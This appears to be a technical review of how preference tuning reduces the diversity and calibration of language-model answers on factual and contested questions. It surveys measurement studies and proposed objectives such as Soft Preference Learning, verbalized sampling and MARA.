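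Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often a model gives only one answer when sampled repeatedly. Liu sampled ten short answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and grouped those whose wording overlapped enough. For the tuned version of Qwen3-14B, all ten answers fell into one group on 40% of the questions. On the first 200 questions, the figure was 28.5%, compared with 1.0% for the base model. The figure varied widely between tuned models, at 5.5% for a Llama with three billion parameters and 1.0% for a Mistral with seven billion.

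When all ten answers agree, any confidence estimate based on resampling is 100%, whether or not the answer is right. Agreement is not a fault in itself, since most of these questions have a correct answer. In one of Liu's examples, all ten answers about eating watermelon seeds were that the seeds pass through the body harmlessly. Answers to a question about Paul Revere's midnight ride split between the famous misquotation and the words historians favour.

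The 40% share of questions whose answers all fell into one group depends heavily on the method. Grouping by embeddings raised it to 79%. On the 200-question subset, grouping answers only when each implied the other gave a share of 6% to 9%. In a test on 50 questions, raising the answer length limit from 40 tokens to 200 cut the share from 32% to 8%, partly because longer answers overlap less.

Some of Liu's checks also raise doubts. Two answers join the same group when their overlap reaches a threshold, so raising the threshold can only split groups. Yet the reported share of questions with a single group rises from 28% at a threshold of 0.3 to 55% at 0.5, which should be impossible. Liu also compared two embedding models and found almost no correlation (0.03) between the numbers of groups they produced for each question. This means the two models barely agree on which questions have the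 least variety, although Liu treats it as independent confirmation. The gap between base and tuned Qwen is more useful than the 40% figure because both models went through the same procedure, and it is in the same direction as the *Spectrum Tuning* results.

Liu attributes the effect to DPO. In the Zephyr family, the share of questions whose ten answers all fell into one group was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised tuning and 4.0% after DPO. But the average number of groups among the ten answers fell from 9.28 to 8.63 with supervised tuning and then to 8.01 with DPO, so the two stages removed almost the same amount of variety. In the Tulu 3 family, the average rose from 9.02 after supervised tuning to 9.31 after DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. As with Olmo 3, the method used in a stage does not predict how much diversity the stage will remove.

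### Stated confidence and guessing

A tuned model's stated confidence can be better calibrated than the probabilities it assigns to its answers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that this was usually true of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on three sets of factual questions. Using stated confidence often cut the calibration error by about half.

Liu got worse results when asking a tuned model whether its own TruthfulQA answers were true. The model endorsed 89.7% of them, but only 41.9% were correct. It was more confident in the correct answer than the incorrect one in only 43% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. A small language model judged which answers were correct, so these percentages are approximate. Still, stated confidence clearly depends on the model and on how one asks for it.

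Reward may discourage expressions of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave a plain statement a score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for one with an expression of certainty and −1.86 for one with an expression of doubt. By the formula for the best policy, the gap of 5.9 between the plain and doubtful statements multiplies the odds of the plain one by about 360 at β = 1, and by far more at the usual settings. Even at the highest possible temperature, language models still preferred expressions of certainty to expressions of doubt.

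Outsiders rarely have a base version of the strongest current models to test, but they can measure how often a model guesses. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a factual knowledge test called AA-Omniscience that lets models decline to answer. The firm takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. It calls this share the hallucination rate.

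This rate measures something narrower than calibration. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it left unanswered. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. It gave 100 wrong answers and left 100 questions unanswered, so its rate is 50%. Another model answers only 500 and gets 400 right. It also gave 100 wrong answers but left 500 questions unanswered, so its rate is 17%. The lower rate makes the second model look much more careful, even though only 80% of its answers are right, compared with 89% of the first model's.

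The rate doesn't use the model's probabilities. A perfectly calibrated model that always gave its best guess and stated its actual confidence would score 100%, the worst possible result. The rate mainly reflects when a model declines to answer, which a developer can influence by rewarding "I don't know". It also gives no information about contested questions, where a guess can't be shown to be wrong.

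### Objections to multiple-choice tests

Much of the evidence about models' opinions comes from asking them to choose among fixed options, and the order of the options can distort the results. A model that always picks the first option looks collapsed onto one answer if the order never changes, but evenly spread if researchers shuffle the options and average the results. Neither result reflects the model's opinions, so a good test has to check whether the model still picks the same answer when that answer moves to another position.

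Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with shuffled options and with different prompt templates, and report that their results held. Three tasks in *Spectrum Tuning* provide another check, because their answers are words ("good" or "bad", "yes" or "no", and the names of colours). The tuned models did worse in eight of the nine comparisons on those tasks, which a bias towards a particular letter can't explain.

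Forced choice is a more serious objection. Companies often train chatbots to avoid taking sides, but survey questions require them to choose an option. The tuned models that Santurkar and colleagues tested rarely chose the option to refuse, in some cases only 1% to 2% of the time. The Anthropic model that Durmus and colleagues tested answered the question about sex between unmarried adults with "Depends on the situation", then added that as an AI system it did not make moral judgments. A tally of answer letters would record the first part as an opinion and omit the second. Findings about whose views a model reflects are therefore much less secure than findings about how concentrated its choices are. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether the tuned models' liberal lean would appear in ordinary conversation.

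The base models' good calibration can also depend on which answer options are offered. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell significantly.

First-token probabilities also may not match what the model then writes, as Wang and colleagues found. The base models in *Spectrum Tuning* don't always give a valid answer, and because of the rescaling, their good scores reflect how they would divide their answers if they did.

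Repeated sampling avoids the problems with answer letters and first-token readings, and studies that used it also found concentrated answers. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave the same survey answer all 50 times in most of the pairings they tested, though they had no base model for comparison. Nakkiran and colleagues compared base and tuned models by sampling and found that the tuned ones were often overconfident. The loss of spread after tuning is therefore not just a product of how answers were measured. The size of the loss is much less certain, because tuning roughly tripled the divergence on GlobalOpinionQA for Gemma and Qwen but raised it by only half for Llama.

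The comparisons of base and tuned models used either open-ended questions with correct answers or contested questions with fixed options. They don't show whether a tuned model that picks A on the income survey would argue only for A in an ordinary reply or explain all four policies.

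## Whether the lost range of views survives in another form

A model that gives the same answer every time may still have information about the other answers. For example, a tuned model that always recommends a higher minimum wage may also be able to explain the case for job training or estimate how many people favour it. Tuning would then have changed the model's usual answer without removing this information, and a different prompt might bring the other answers back.

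### Several short answers merged into one long one

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett argue that the variety lost in tuning was either worthless or now appears within individual responses. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version, sampling five responses to each of 434 short questions on controversial topics. A measure of word overlap between responses to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36 after tuning. But the tuned responses were eleven times as long, and GPT-4 rated their helpfulness at 4.78 out of 5, compared with 2.21 for the base model.

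Most base-model responses said either yes or no, while most chat responses presented both sides, consistently across samples. Someone who asked five times might see both sides among the base model's replies, but would see both in nearly every chat model reply. This is the shift from distributional to Overton pluralism in the paper's title. Sorensen and colleagues had suggested that RLHF might have this effect if users like such replies, and at β = 0.1 even a modest preference for balance would be enough to produce it.

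Longer texts on the same subject tend to share more words, which could explain some of the rise in similarity. Length can't explain all of it, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses were only a quarter as long as the chat model's and overlapped even more (0.45).

To see what tuning had removed, Lake and colleagues used another 50 open-ended questions. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base-model response was and how fully a chat response covered its content. The content that the chat model left out came mostly from unhelpful responses, so they conclude that tuning loses little of value. However, GPT-4 is itself tuned and may mark down an unusual opinion for the same reasons a reward model would. The label "both" isn't always a good sign either, since one of the controversial questions asks whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark.

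Prompting alone could also make the base model behave like the chat model. Three worked examples in the prompt made its responses more than five times as long and more consistent. With better-chosen examples and hints about content, its responses resembled the chat model's about as closely as the chat model's resembled one another. The base model could therefore already produce the balanced answer. This doesn't show that a tuned model can still produce everything its base model could.

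### Whether people find their own view in the response

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, used human raters instead of a judge model. They recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions about politics, family, work and values. For each of three questions, participants wrote down their own view and rated how well each of eight models' responses represented it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). Participants also voted on one another's statements, and an algorithm grouped those who voted alike. Each group counted as one viewpoint. A response covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating of it is at least 4, and a model's score is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over the questions.

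The eight models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, scored between 0.35 and 0.42 after adjustment for question difficulty. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.17, so a typical response represents more than one view but fewer than half. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. The models averaged 0.48 on this version, and only DeepSeek V3, at 0.53, beat the 0.52 that a response would get for representing the largest group alone.

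The algorithm found six viewpoints on gun control, and seven of the eight models covered none of them. On a universal basic income, the best four models covered two of six viewpoints, and only 8% of participants held those two.

These results are compatible with the chat model's two-sided answers. Someone who strongly favours a basic income may give a 3 to a reply that spends equal space on its cost, so a reply that presents both sides can leave both supporters and opponents feeling unrepresented. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also object that yes-or-no questions are unrealistic, and their six viewpoints on gun control support this.

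A perfect score of 1.0 isn't a realistic target, though. Each question had only about 60 participants, and some groups had just one person. The question about firing government workers had 19 groups, too many for a single reply to plausibly satisfy. The weighted score depends much less on these tiny groups, so its average of 0.48 is the stronger evidence that responses leave out common views.

If a viewpoint counts as covered whenever any of the eight models covers it, the unweighted score rises to 0.69. Much of what one model leaves out therefore appears in another's responses, although taking the best of eight noisy ratings would raise the score somewhat even if the models were equally good. A single response that merges views still falls well short of covering the full range. The study tested no base models, so it can't show whether tuning raised or lowered coverage.

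Later models did no better. When Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the participants' ratings on the 15 political questions, Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of the eleven models tested this way. The predictions are rough, since the predicted score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.10 too high.

The models could have included at least some of the missing views. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that responses cover fewer of the claims people make about a topic once the user has revealed a belief. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so the omitted claims must still be available to it. Training can also raise coverage. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 23.2 on an automated test with five perspectives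 when its prompt asked for several views, and 41.3 after training for coverage. But *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the views must also be checked for validity, because a model could otherwise raise its coverage score by adding views that nobody holds.

### Answering as a respondent and estimating the shares

A model may also contain information about how opinion divides that doesn't appear in any ordinary reply. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) separates two tasks that earlier work often mixed. In emulation, a model answers as one survey participant 100 times, and the researchers count its answers. In estimation, it predicts what percentage of people would choose each option.

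The study used 59 Pew questions about economic issues, each with four options, and three pairs of base and post-trained models. The models answered for Americans in general and for six groups, such as Republicans and people with high incomes. In the emulation task, the models replied in free text without seeing the options, and a judge model matched each reply to an option. The table shows the average total variation from the real survey, with the base model first. An even split across the four options would score 0.271.

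| Model | Estimation | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.236 → 0.213 | 0.263 → 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.278 → 0.285 | 0.248 → 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.223 → 0.185 | 0.274 → 0.427 |

The tuned 32-billion-parameter Olmo was off by 0.185 when it estimated the shares and by 0.427 when it answered as a participant, so it had information about the spread of opinion that its own answers did not reflect. Most of this information seems to come from before tuning, since the base models' estimates were nearly as good as the tuned models', and the smaller Olmo's base version did slightly better than its tuned one. Claude Opus 4.6, which has no public base version, made the best estimates, with an error of 0.142.

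The base models were better emulators than the tuned ones, but not good ones. By total variation, they did about as well as an even split across the options. Some of their error is noise, because even a perfect emulator could miss by about 0.07 with only 100 answers. They did better on the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for the order of the options, averaging 0.42 to 0.46 against 0.58 for an even split. When they missed, they tended to choose a neighbouring option.

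The prompt for Americans in general told the tuned models to reflect the full range of American opinion, but their errors were still between 0.29 and 0.45. Each of the 100 attempts was separate, so a model could not balance its answer against earlier ones. It could only follow the instruction by choosing at random, which tuned models do badly. The tuned models also made differences between groups about twice as large as in the survey, while base models made them about 70% as large.

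Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a tuned model always speaks as an assistant, so it gives an assistant's impression of a Republican instead of answering as one. They acknowledge that a loss of entropy alone could explain the results equally well.

Good estimates are limited evidence that the range of views survives, because Pew collected these answers in 2019 and the models may have read published results. A model could recall that 20% of people favour a policy without being able to argue for it. The one-sided models that Dierking and colleagues trained had largely lost the ability to take the other side on request.

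### Why a higher temperature recovers little

A high temperature, which might bring out answers that a model knows but rarely samples, still left the tuned models in the emulation test with less varied answers than the base models. The tuned models ran at a temperature of 1.5, and their answers to the same question were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' were, measured by shared word pairs.

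A temperature of 1.5 has little effect on a large lead. In the income example, it lowers A's share under the best policy at β = 0.1 from 99.996% to 99.86%. Recovering the original shares would require a temperature of 10, as with the 80/20 split.

In free text, the same temperature applies to every token. Suppose that at one point in a sentence, the only token that makes sense has 99.99% of the probability, and 100,000 nonsensical tokens share the other 0.01% evenly. At a temperature of 1.5, the nonsensical tokens' combined share rises to 9%, and at 10 it exceeds 99.9%. Real models don't spread probability so evenly over unlikely tokens, but there are always far more wrong words than alternative opinions, so the text tends to break down before the minority view returns. A common safeguard is to sample only from the tokens that make up the top 90% of the probability. That would remove the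 nonsense, but also job training, which has about 0.004% in this example.

Temperature worked better in Kadavath and colleagues' tests of factual questions because a single token gave the whole answer. In an essay, most of the added randomness affects the wording. Once a reply has opened by praising the minimum wage, a less predictable choice of adjectives won't change its position. Slocum and colleagues report that their training method, which has an effect similar to temperature, gives a better trade-off between diversity and quality than changing the temperature does.

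### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues instead propose changing the request, using a method they call verbalized sampling. They prompt the model for several responses, typically five, with a probability for each. A program can then pick one at random according to those probabilities. A model that always answers A when asked directly might list all four income policies and give them 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. Repeated draws by the program would then produce the spread of answers that sampling the model directly does not.

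Their explanation is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. A request for one joke therefore gets a familiar joke, while a request for a distribution gets a distribution, which they argue should resemble the one the model learned from its training text. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over US states, its stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often the states' names appear in RedPajama, a public collection of training text (a KL divergence of 0.12). Direct requests for a state kept producing a few names, such as California and Texas.

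The same study also tracked the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model through its training stages on a poem-writing task. The base model's diversity score, based on embeddings, was 45.4%. With direct requests, the score was 20.8% after supervised tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30% throughout tuning, or two-thirds of the base model's level. DPO halved the variety of poems people would get by asking directly, but left the variety the model could produce almost unchanged. The missing third may be a real loss, or it may have been incoherent text from the base model.

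Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct requests across poems, stories and jokes. The increase was larger for bigger models, and the method also beat direct requests at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4.

Some of the benefit comes from just asking for a list. When people rated how different the two jokes in a pair were on a scale from 1 to 4, direct requests averaged 1.83, lists 2.93, and lists with probabilities 3.01. For stories, lists hardly helped (2.76, up from 2.74), but adding probabilities raised the average to 3.06. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit from the probabilities on simple questions with many valid answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, adding probabilities to a request for all the answers lowered its coverage from 92.8% to 87.2% with one prompt and raised it from 76.3% to 77.6% with another.

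Asking a model to list answers to a contested question can recover the range of views, but not how many people hold each one. The probabilities the model states for each answer might supply those proportions, provided the prompt specifies whose opinions it means. Probabilities that match the RedPajama text corpus reflect how often people write something, which can differ from how many people believe it.

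Zhang and colleagues' closest test of a population's behaviour used conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity; they did not focus on political opinions. With verbalized sampling, the simulated donations were closer to the amounts people really gave, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller model fine-tuned on the human conversations. These results depend on the special prompt, so a user who asks the plain question will still get A unless developers train models to sample from the distributions they can state.

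### The range of claims across many prompts

Because people word their questions differently, a population of users might receive varied information even if each prompt gets nearly the same reply every time. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What and Whose Knowledge?* by giving 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They used a language model to break the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, then grouped claims that meant the same thing.

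They measured diversity by taking the exponential of the entropy, which gives the number of equally common claims that would be just as spread out. On this scale, the imagined income survey has 3.2 effective answers out of four, and the model that puts 99% on A has 1.07. Because a larger sample turns up more rare claims, they also trimmed the samples so that each captured a similar share of its model's full range.

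Diversity has generally risen over the past three years in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5 scored highest, at 2,621 effective claims per topic, but the top 40 Google results for each topic contained 3,110, which is 18.7% more. University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) misstates this as GPT-5's information being at least 18.7% less varied, when the correct figure is about 16%. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers searched only for each topic's name, and the pages they collected covered a much smaller share of the claims available through search than the models' samples covered of the models' full range. The gap is also much larger for a typical model, which averaged about 940 effective claims from memory and 1,600 when given passages from the search results.

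The rise over time is good news, but it doesn't show that tuning now narrows the range of views less. The study included no base models, and newer models differ from older ones in many other ways. The score also counts claims rather than viewpoints, so a model that adds ten facts about the Berlin Wall raises its score without expressing a new opinion. False claims count as much as true ones, which may partly explain why small models scored higher than large ones, although Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more and so repeat the same material.

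Models can also express a wide range of views across prompts but only a narrow range on any one question. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) finds that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to the same few standard ones.

The gain from retrieval was larger for countries whose search results were more varied (a correlation of 0.73), which suggests that some of the missing range is not simply hidden by tuning. If the models already had all these claims and only failed to express them, the variety of the supplied passages should matter little. The searches ran from the United States, and American topics were among those that gained most.

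Models may lack local knowledge about some countries altogether. Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries, and did not reflect the local articles more for any country. But the requests were in English, so the models may have learned the local accounts and express them only when asked in the local language.

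## Changing the preference objective to keep minority answers

Developers who want replies to vary without a special prompt can change what preference tuning optimizes. Researchers have proposed many such objectives, which would produce quite different distributions of answers to the income question. Some target only more variety, so any reduction in A's 99.996% share would satisfy them. Some target equal shares for all answers that score well enough, which gives each policy 25% if all four qualify. Others target the raters' shares, such as 55/20/15/10, or shares the developer sets in advance.

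Distributional calibration requires a target distribution, which can only be the raters' shares or the developer's. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* adds that anyone who claims this calibration must state whose preferences the target represents and show that the shares match and that no answer has dropped out. Most experiments so far measure variety or reward instead.

### Splitting the KL penalty in two

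The ordinary KL penalty rewards entropy and also rewards answers that the reference model found likely, with β as the weight on both. Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives entropy its own weight, α. It maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) + α H(π) + β Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y),

where H(π) is the policy's entropy. Setting α equal to β gives back the usual objective. The best policy is

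π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α).

If the Bradley-Terry model fits the votes, this raises the raters' shares to the power 1/α, rather than the 1/β of ordinary tuning. A developer can choose this exponent without changing the weight of reward relative to the reference model's preferences.

The table keeps β at 0.1 and varies α. The middle column is for a neutral reference model. The last column is for the earlier case where 80% of raters favour A over B but the reference model gives A only 1%.

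| α | Shares for A / B / C / D, from 55 / 20 / 15 / 10 | A's share when the reference model gives it 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary tuning) | 99.996 / 0.004 / under 0.001 / under 0.001 | 99.99% |
| 0.2 | 99.2 / 0.6 / 0.15 / 0.02 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 81 / 11 / 6 / 3 | 86% |
| 1 | 55 / 20 / 15 / 10 | 72% |

With ordinary tuning, no value of β gave 80% both in the last column and on a question where the reference model was neutral. Separate weights of α = 1 and β = 0.1 give 72% and 80%, respectively, which solves most of that problem. Lowering β to zero would solve the rest, but it has a drawback discussed below.

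Slocum and colleagues call α/β a "global temperature" because the best policy is the ordinary tuned policy with each whole text's probability raised to the power β/α. Unlike the usual token-by-token temperature, a global temperature never changes which text is most likely.

### What the experiments found

Slocum and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter Mistral models with β held at 0.1. For the diversity tests, they raised α/β from 1 to 11. They sampled 16 replies to each of 500 prompts and paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised token temperature in all nine combinations. In six of them, it also beat DPO combined with sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens.

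The experiment closest to contested questions used the Political Compass, a quiz that asks people whether they agree with 60 political statements. Each model wrote 32 replies to each statement, and GPT-4o mini rated the replies from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). At α/β = 2, the ratings for a typical statement varied more than with ordinary DPO and about as much as with DPO at a token temperature of 1.4. The replies at α/β = 2 stayed readable, while those from DPO at 1.4 broke down into run-together words and bits of code.

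This is encouraging, but α/β = 2 means α = 0.2, and at that value the formula still gives A 99.2% of the answers to the income question. The test also did not compare the ratings with how any group of people answers the quiz.

In the maths tests, greater variety helped on hard problems but reduced first-attempt accuracy on easy ones. On hard GSM8K problems, the share solved at least once in 128 attempts was 49% with DPO, 54% with DPO at a token temperature of 1.1, and 58% with Soft Preference Learning at α/β = 1.1. On easy problems, 34% of first attempts were correct with DPO and 24% with Soft Preference Learning. The advantage on hard GSM8K problems disappeared when both methods used min-p sampling, which drops tokens much less likely than the top one, but an advantage remained on a harder set of competition problems.

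On two sets of multiple-choice questions with correct answers, DPO worsened a supervised model's confidence calibration. Modest increases in α/β brought calibration error below the supervised model's, with about the same accuracy as DPO.

Slocum and colleagues found that the method worked best with α between β and 1. Quality fell as α rose, and they suspect that noisy votes were part of the reason, since the majority view does less to override raters' mistakes when α is higher. A single α applies to every prompt in a training run, so the setting that suits arithmetic will suppress minority answers on political questions. A developer could in principle use a different α for contested prompts, but would first need a way to identify them.

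### Does α = 1 give a proper scoring rule?

Slocum and colleagues state that with α = 1 their method is a proper scoring rule, weighted by the reference model. There is something to this. If the reward is r(y) = ln p(y) plus a constant, where p(y) is the share of raters who put y first, then at α = 1 and β = 0 the objective is

Σ π(y) ln p(y) − Σ π(y) ln π(y) + constant = −KL(π ‖ p) + constant.

This has a single maximum, where the policy answers in exactly the raters' shares. A strictly proper rule gives a forecaster the same incentive.

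But a scoring rule, as Gneiting and Raftery define it, compares a forecast with what actually happened. This objective compares the policy with a reward model's estimate of p, averaged over the policy's own answers. If the estimate is wrong, the policy copies the error but no longer magnifies it much. An error of 0.1 in a reward gap changes the odds by about 11%, whereas in ordinary tuning at β = 0.01 it changes them by a factor of 22,000.

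The version of the method that works like DPO has a better claim to the name, because it trains on the votes directly. At α = 1 and β = 0, its loss for a vote of y over y′ is

−ln [π(y) / (π(y) + π(y′))].

This is the log loss on a forecast of which of two replies a rater will pick. When β is above zero, the reference model also shifts the result. If raters split evenly between two answers and the reference model favours one by 99 to 1, the best policy at α = 1 and β = 0.1 gives the favoured answer 61% of the time and the other 39%.

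The larger gap is between pairwise votes and first choices. In the earlier example, A had 55% of first choices but B earned the highest Bradley-Terry reward. At α = 1 and β = 0, the best policy for those votes answers A 25% of the time, B 47%, C 21% and D 8%. Its total variation distance from the survey's first choices is 0.33, worse than the 0.30 of an even split.

The 55% in the table's last row therefore depends on an assumption about how people rank the options they did not choose.

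### Preference matching

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li, Su and colleagues (2024) reached the α = 1, β = 0 case from the other direction, by asking what penalty would make a policy reproduce the reward model's preferences exactly. They call the result preference matching.

Suppose the objective is Σ π(y)[r(y) + R(π(y))] for some unknown function R. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't help, so r + R(π) + πR′(π) must have the same value for every answer. Preference matching requires π = e^r/Z, which means r = ln π + ln Z. Substituting this gives a differential equation,

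R(π) + πR′(π) = −ln π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of πR(π). Integrating gives R(π) = −ln π, apart from terms that do not affect the best policy. The average of −ln π is the entropy, so an entropy bonus with a weight of 1 is essentially the only penalty of this form that works. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL penalty with a related divergence does not remove the bias, and that stopping training early cannot remove it entirely because training still moves the policy toward a biased target.

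Dropping the reference model causes a problem that doesn't show up in the income survey, which has only four answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 possible texts of 200 tokens. Perhaps 10^60 of them make sense, if a writer has about two reasonable choices at each token. Entropy counts sensible and nonsensical texts equally. To keep nonsense in the minority, a reward model would have to score sensible text more than 2,000 points higher, whereas a 99/1 vote corresponds to a gap of 4.6 points.

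Xiao and colleagues therefore use a conditional version, which applies the matching only to responses that resemble natural language. They tested it on Llama-2-7B and on OPT-1.3B, a smaller open model, and measured the KL divergence between each tuned model and its reward model's preferences. Compared with standard RLHF, the divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. More than half the mismatch remained in both models, and using this measure means treating the reward model's preferences as the truth.

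The same count of texts implies that, under Soft Preference Learning with α/β = 11, the best policy would be almost entirely nonsense unless the reference model gave each nonsensical token a probability below about 10^−50. Yet Slocum and colleagues report that even their highest settings never produced mostly nonsense, probably because training compared only pairs of fluent replies and stopped far from the optimum. If so, the formula for the best policy also poorly predicts the shares of opinion the trained model would give at α = 1.

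### First choices from pairwise votes

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* addresses the gap between votes and first choices. It aims for population-proportional alignment, in which each answer's probability is at least some fixed fraction of the share of raters who put it first. If the fraction is 1, the probabilities equal the shares. The most direct way to achieve this is to pick a rater at random and give that person's favourite answer, which voting theorists call random dictatorship.

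No method can match a model's answers to raters' first choices from pairwise votes alone, because different populations can cast identical votes. Suppose half of raters rank three policies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise vote is a tie, and nobody puts B first. If all six possible rankings are equally common, every pairwise vote is still a tie, but a third of raters put B first. A developer who sees only the votes can't tell whether the model should never answer B or answer B a third of the time.

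The votes do limit each answer's possible share of first choices. Everyone who puts an answer first votes for it in every comparison, so that share can't exceed the answer's worst pairwise result. In the income example, this caps A at 55%, B at 45%, C at 15% and D at 10%. The shares must also add up to 100%, so A has at least 30% and B at least 20%. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* works with the whole set of populations that could have produced the votes, and doesn't need raters to be labeled by group.

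Such caps can be useful. For example, a policy that sets each answer's probability in proportion to its cap gives the four answers 44%, 36%, 12% and 8% of the time.

| Policy for the same pairwise votes | A / B / C / D | Total variation from first choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning, β = 0.1 | 0.2 / 99.8 / 0.03 / 0 | 0.80 |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1 and β = 0 | 25 / 47 / 21 / 8 | 0.33 |
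| Even split | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.30 |
| In proportion to the caps | 44 / 36 / 12 / 8 | 0.16 |

Under the last policy, every group gets at least 80% of its share, and A is again the most common answer. B still gets too large a share, because these votes could have come from a population in which 45% put B first.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* also limits what a group can gain by voting insincerely. The maximum probability the group can secure for its favourite answer rises linearly with the group's size and reaches 100% only if the group includes everyone. With a slope of 0.8, for example, a group of 10% could not push its favourite above 28%. Ordinary reward maximization has no such limit, and near a tie a few changed votes can switch the model from always giving one answer to always giving the other.

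The approach counts only first choices, so an answer that 10% of people love and 90% detest is due the same share as one that 10% love and everyone else finds acceptable. The method has a setting that gradually shifts the result from proportional shares towards the option that beats every other in a pairwise vote, which here is A. A developer who wants compromise answers like B would need a different rule. Asking raters directly for their first choice would remove the ambiguity about shares, though collecting full rankings becomes expensive when there are many possible replies.

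### Treating good answers equally

Other methods come from maths, programming and drug discovery, where the goal is to find many good answers and their proportions don't matter.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which leaves the KL penalty alone and adjusts the rewards. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the answers above it, the one that the reference model finds most likely becomes the anchor, z. Every other good answer y then receives the reward

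r(z) + β [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)].

Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy cancels π_ref(y), so all answers that pass the threshold end up equally likely. If A and B both pass and the reference model makes A 99 times as likely as B, then at β = 0.1 B's reward is 0.46 higher than A's, which is just enough to offset the difference in probability.

In a simple test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen model with three billion parameters to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one number, while many MARA runs gave the two about equally often. On creative writing prompts, an ordinary method averaged 3.9 distinct kinds of response, compared with 4.1 for MARA and 4.6 for a version with a forward KL penalty. Only the increase for the forward KL version is clearly larger than the sampling error, and a measure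 based on embeddings barely changed.

On a contested question, the result depends too much on the threshold. An answer just below it gets almost no probability when β is small, while one just above it gets as much as the most popular answer. MARA also equalizes the probabilities of individual texts, not of opinions, so if nine of every ten good replies argue for a higher minimum wage, a model that chooses evenly among good replies will argue for it 90% of the time.

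Sinha and colleagues use inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy currently gives it. In their simplified model of training, an answer's score then rises at a rate of r_i − p_i Σr instead of p_i(r_i − r̄), where Σr is the sum of all the rewards. In the earlier example, A and B earn 1, C and D earn 0, and the policy starts at 55/20/15/10. With scaling, A's score at first falls at a rate of 0.1 while B's rises at 0.6, and training settles only when each has half the probability.

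In general, the process converges to giving each answer a probability proportional to its reward, so its relevance to contested questions depends on the reward. If the reward is 1 for agreeing with a randomly chosen respondent and 0 otherwise, each answer's average reward equals its share of survey responses, and the method would reproduce those shares instead of always answering A.

Only the differences between Bradley-Terry rewards matter, so a developer can add any constant to all of them without changing the votes they predict. But the constant does change the result if each answer's probability is set in proportion to its reward. For an 80/20 split in votes, rewards of 1.39 and 0 would give 100/0, while 2.39 and 1 would give 71/29 and 11.39 and 10 would give 53/47.

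Sinha and colleagues combined the scaling with GRPO and tested it on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles whose valid answers can all be listed. The share of valid answers that the trained model found rose from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional shapes, and from 10% to 61% on logical rules. In practice, though, the method estimates each outcome's probability by counting identical outcomes in a group of samples, so a rare answer that the group misses still gets no credit, as in ordinary GRPO. Applying the method to opinions would also require a classifier to decide when two essays count as the same outcome.

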